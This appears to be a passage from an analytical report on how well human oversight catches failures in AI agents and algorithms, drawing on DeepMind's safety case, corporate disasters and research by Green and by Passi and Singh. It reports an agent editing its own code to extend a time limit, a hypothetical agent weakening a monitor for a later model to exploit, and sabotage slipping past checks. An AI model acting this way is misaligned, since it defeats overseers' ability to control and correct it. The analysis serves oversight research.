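A single counterexample refutes a claim that people "cannot" do something. If severe harm means a loss of more than $1 billion, the CrowdStrike and Société Générale incidents are both counterexamples, while Knight Capital's loss was well below the threshold. But DeepMind never adopted that threshold. In a separate paper, it described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold for society to decide. A trading loss at one bank would hardly fit that description, and whether the CrowdStrike outage does is debatable. The reviewers reply,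 reasonably, that nobody can check a claim about severe harm until its author defines the term.

Someone defending DeepMind might add that Knight's controls were below the ordinary standard, since the SEC charged the firm with breaking a rule on market access. This defence comes close to making the premise unfalsifiable, because no disaster could count against ordinary oversight if every failure is taken as proof that the oversight was not ordinary.

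A better objection is that two of the three cases were accidents, whereas DeepMind was writing about scheming. But the reviewers had asked DeepMind what its main claim meant and understood it to cover severe harm whether or not the model was scheming, so on that reading accidents count fully. Accidents also matter for scheming, because they show that a harmful change can pass ordinary checks without concealment, and a saboteur could submit the same change. Companies release so many changes that a faulty one can get through by luck, whereas a saboteur would have the harder task of knowing in advance which flaw the checks would miss, unless it was an agent that could make thousands of attempts, which might not need to know.

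The Société Générale case is the closest match to scheming because Kerviel deliberately deceived his overseers, though he was not trying to make the bank lose money. He was a fairly junior trader, and his cover stories worked partly because controllers did not pursue their doubts. The case is therefore good evidence that large harm does not require exceptional stealth. It does not show how often ordinary oversight fails, because nobody knows how many traders tried something similar and were caught early.

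DeepMind could defend a weaker premise, that ordinary oversight usually stops people from causing severe harm. The safety case would then need an estimate of how often this happens, and a model much less stealthy than the stealthiest humans might sometimes evade oversight.

### Reasons to rely on people anyway

Human oversight is still useful even though this premise fails, because people often know things that neither the AI system nor its automatic checks take into account. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society (Passi and Singh, 2026), describes a laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test AI agents on routine analysis. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its answer was within the permitted margin, so it would have passed a check of the output alone. When the team reviewed the agent's steps,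 they found that it had used a single fly, which happened to be close to the average, to represent the whole group. The scientists recognised the error because they knew that the laboratory's method was to calculate a figure for each fly first.

Unlike many reviewers, these scientists had time and were looking for faults, but people also catch errors in routine work. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors made by a tool that helps them decide which families to investigate. People can also stop deliberate attacks, as when a reviewer rejected malicious code from Claude Mythos 5.

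Accountability is another reason to keep people involved. An organisation can question a reviewer and a court can hold one responsible, so the reviewer has a reason to take care and an injured person has someone to complain to. Accountability works only if the reviewer had a realistic chance of preventing the harm.

Organisations can also repair an oversight procedure after it fails, often within days and without retraining a model, as OpenAI did with its 30-minute rule. This works only if someone discovers the failure and the first failure is small enough to recover from. The ability to make repairs is therefore a good reason to rely on human review for refund requests, but a poor one for work that could help someone make a biological weapon.

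### How oversight rules can protect a flawed system

Green, a scholar of government technology, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and official guides on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. The others call for officials to keep their discretion or for human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that officials can satisfy the restrictions on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves every decision, and that the other policies require people to oversee algorithms in ways they do badly. In several parts of the United States, for example, judges often overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial. They also tended to be harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score.

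Green's more original argument is that these rules can do harm even where they add a real check. An agency that would never let a flawed algorithm decide cases alone may adopt it because a person will review the results. Suppose an agency rejects any unsupervised system that wrongly denies benefits to more than 2% of applicants, but accepts one that wrongly denies them to 5% because staff will check every case. If staff catch 40% of the errors, 3% of applicants are still wrongly denied benefits. Despite the review, applicants are worse off than they would be under an unsupervised system that met the 2% limit.

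In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they kept their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, and if it may change one, the court's worries about its accuracy and fairness remain.

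Oversight rules can also move blame onto people with little power. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology's suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

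*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a related mistake by lawmakers, the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into the trap when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses, assuming the combination will automatically have the strengths of both.

Many experiments support Green's claim that people are unreliable at correcting algorithms, although the results vary with the task. One remedy that Green considered promising, asking people for their own view first, later failed in the heart-sound experiment. Green's other claim, that oversight rules encourage agencies to adopt bad systems, rests on examples. Nobody seems to have compared what agencies adopt with and without such rules, and without the rules some agencies might have used the same algorithms with no human check.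 Green does not propose removing people. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the EU's AI Act, also criticises the law's assumptions about human judgement but calls human oversight a necessary safeguard.

### Agents that work faster than their reviewers

Green wrote mainly about algorithms that give one score or recommendation at a time. An agent takes many steps, and the reviewer may have to understand all of them. Passi and Singh describe a study in which five cooperating agents answered a question about which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take about half an hour, probably longer than looking up the answer.

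Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four parts: knowing what the system can do, observing what it is doing, controlling what it may do, and intervening in time. In the products they studied, developers had concentrated on intervention, through pause buttons and requests for approval, because these are easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. Without such an account, people may not know when to press the pause button. Better agents may make oversight harder, because long stretches of good work encourage people to stop checking. Passi and Singh still think human oversight will always be necessary, because agents will never be free of failures.

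Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight can reinforce itself, because a developer who trains the next model on tired users' approvals may teach it to repeat the bad actions those users let through.

Some companies that sell agents have reached similar conclusions. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, as saying that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares the decline to alert fatigue among hospital staff. The quotations include no figures, but Anthropic's testers showed a similar decline, refusing fewer dangerous commands the longer their sessions lasted.

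Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end", in which each agent has its own identity, narrow permissions and a complete record of its actions, and the employee who set it to work is accountable for what it does. This gives employees a reason to be careful about what they delegate. But it could also produce moral crumple zones, because an employee may be held responsible for thousands of actions that nobody could have followed. Whether this arrangement is fair depends on how much control the employee has over the agent's permissions.

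Hembree notes that Amazon has a commercial interest in this argument, because a customer who must approve every action will run fewer agents. Other companies' support for it is also less direct than it may seem. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that Google, Microsoft and IBM agree with Amazon, but according to Hembree, Google was describing automated cyber defence that people supervise, and IBM was calling for human accountability at every stage of development and warning against "liability laundering". IBM's position is closer to Green's than to a plan for removing checkpoints.

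### What could replace routine approval

Critics of routine approval propose other barriers, but people design those too. An engineer chooses what triggers a shutdown, an administrator writes the list of permissions, lawyers negotiate what inspectors may see, and a manager sets the release schedule. Any of these choices can create a latent condition. Automatic barriers have an advantage over a reviewer's attention because an organisation can test the same rule thousands of times, whereas a reviewer who caught an error yesterday may miss it today. However, a flaw in the rule affects every case.

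Automatic shutdown is most useful when harm builds up faster than people can respond. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute. If the losses were steady, stopping trading after 30 minutes would have meant a loss of about $300 million, compared with about $10 million for an automatic cut-off after one minute. But the trigger has to detect the problem, and stopping has to limit the harm. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update within an hour and a half, but the computers that had already crashed still needed repair. An unnecessary shutdown can also be harmful if it halts a hospital's records or a bank's payments.

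The switch also has to be beyond the agent's reach. Passi and Singh describe The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, has argued that AI safety cannot rely on an "emergency brake" (Moore, 2026, *'Get the foundation right'*).

Narrower permissions reduce the need for a human to stop an AI agent. An agent that cannot read customer records cannot copy them to a test server, even if a reviewer overlooks something. Skai.gr's *AWS* (2026) reports that Garman has called for limits on agents' access, stricter controls and continuous monitoring. Limiting access is also a better response to the corporate disasters than adding reviewers. In Barrett and colleagues' analysis, the important factor at Knight Capital and CrowdStrike was the combination of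 access to a powerful route into live systems and the failure of ordinary controls.

But useful work requires access, and staff under pressure tend to grant more of it. Limits can also apply to the wrong quantity. Kerviel's fictitious trades made his net position look small, so limits on that figure did not stop him. Barrett and colleagues warn that many copies of an AI agent, each with modest permissions, could together have close to an administrator's control of a network. The bank would therefore have to limit what all its agents can do together, which is much harder to work out than the permissions of one.

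Independent inspection can reveal flaws that an organisation has stopped noticing. The DeepMind review found serious gaps in about four person-months, mostly from public documents. Its timing is a problem, though, because a three-month review of a safety case that is valid for four months leaves only one month to use the result. To check whether the claimed oversight takes place, inspectors also need more than the written argument, and Barrett and colleagues recommend giving them logs, monitor results and examples of near misses. Singh argues that they also need enough time, permission to examine the company's decisions, and protection against losing access when their findings are unwelcome. He reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees.

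Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm for important decisions, it should have to justify the choice in writing, show evidence that any planned human oversight works, and obtain approval after public review. This puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the system instead of the clerk who operates it. However, the evidence can go out of date with the next software update, and a public review may attract few people able to judge technical claims. Private companies are also unlikely to accept such a requirement voluntarily.

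Slower deployment gives every other safeguard more time to work. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of the affected computers first and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Passi and Singh similarly want organisations to keep deliberate points of "friction", where people can inspect or stop an agent's work before it continues.

Delay helps only with failures that appear while someone is looking. Kerviel's deception went on for more than a year. Barrett and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agent slightly weakens a monitor and nothing happens until a more capable model exploits the gap, months or years later. Delaying a security update also leaves customers exposed to the attacks it would have blocked. Competition discourages delay too, and Garman, while rejecting reliance on an emergency brake, urged companies to be bold in deploying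 AI. An organisation could match the delay to the damage a mistake might do. The bank might release a change to a web page within hours, but test any change to its monitors for weeks with seeded errors, because a fault in a monitor could hide later faults.
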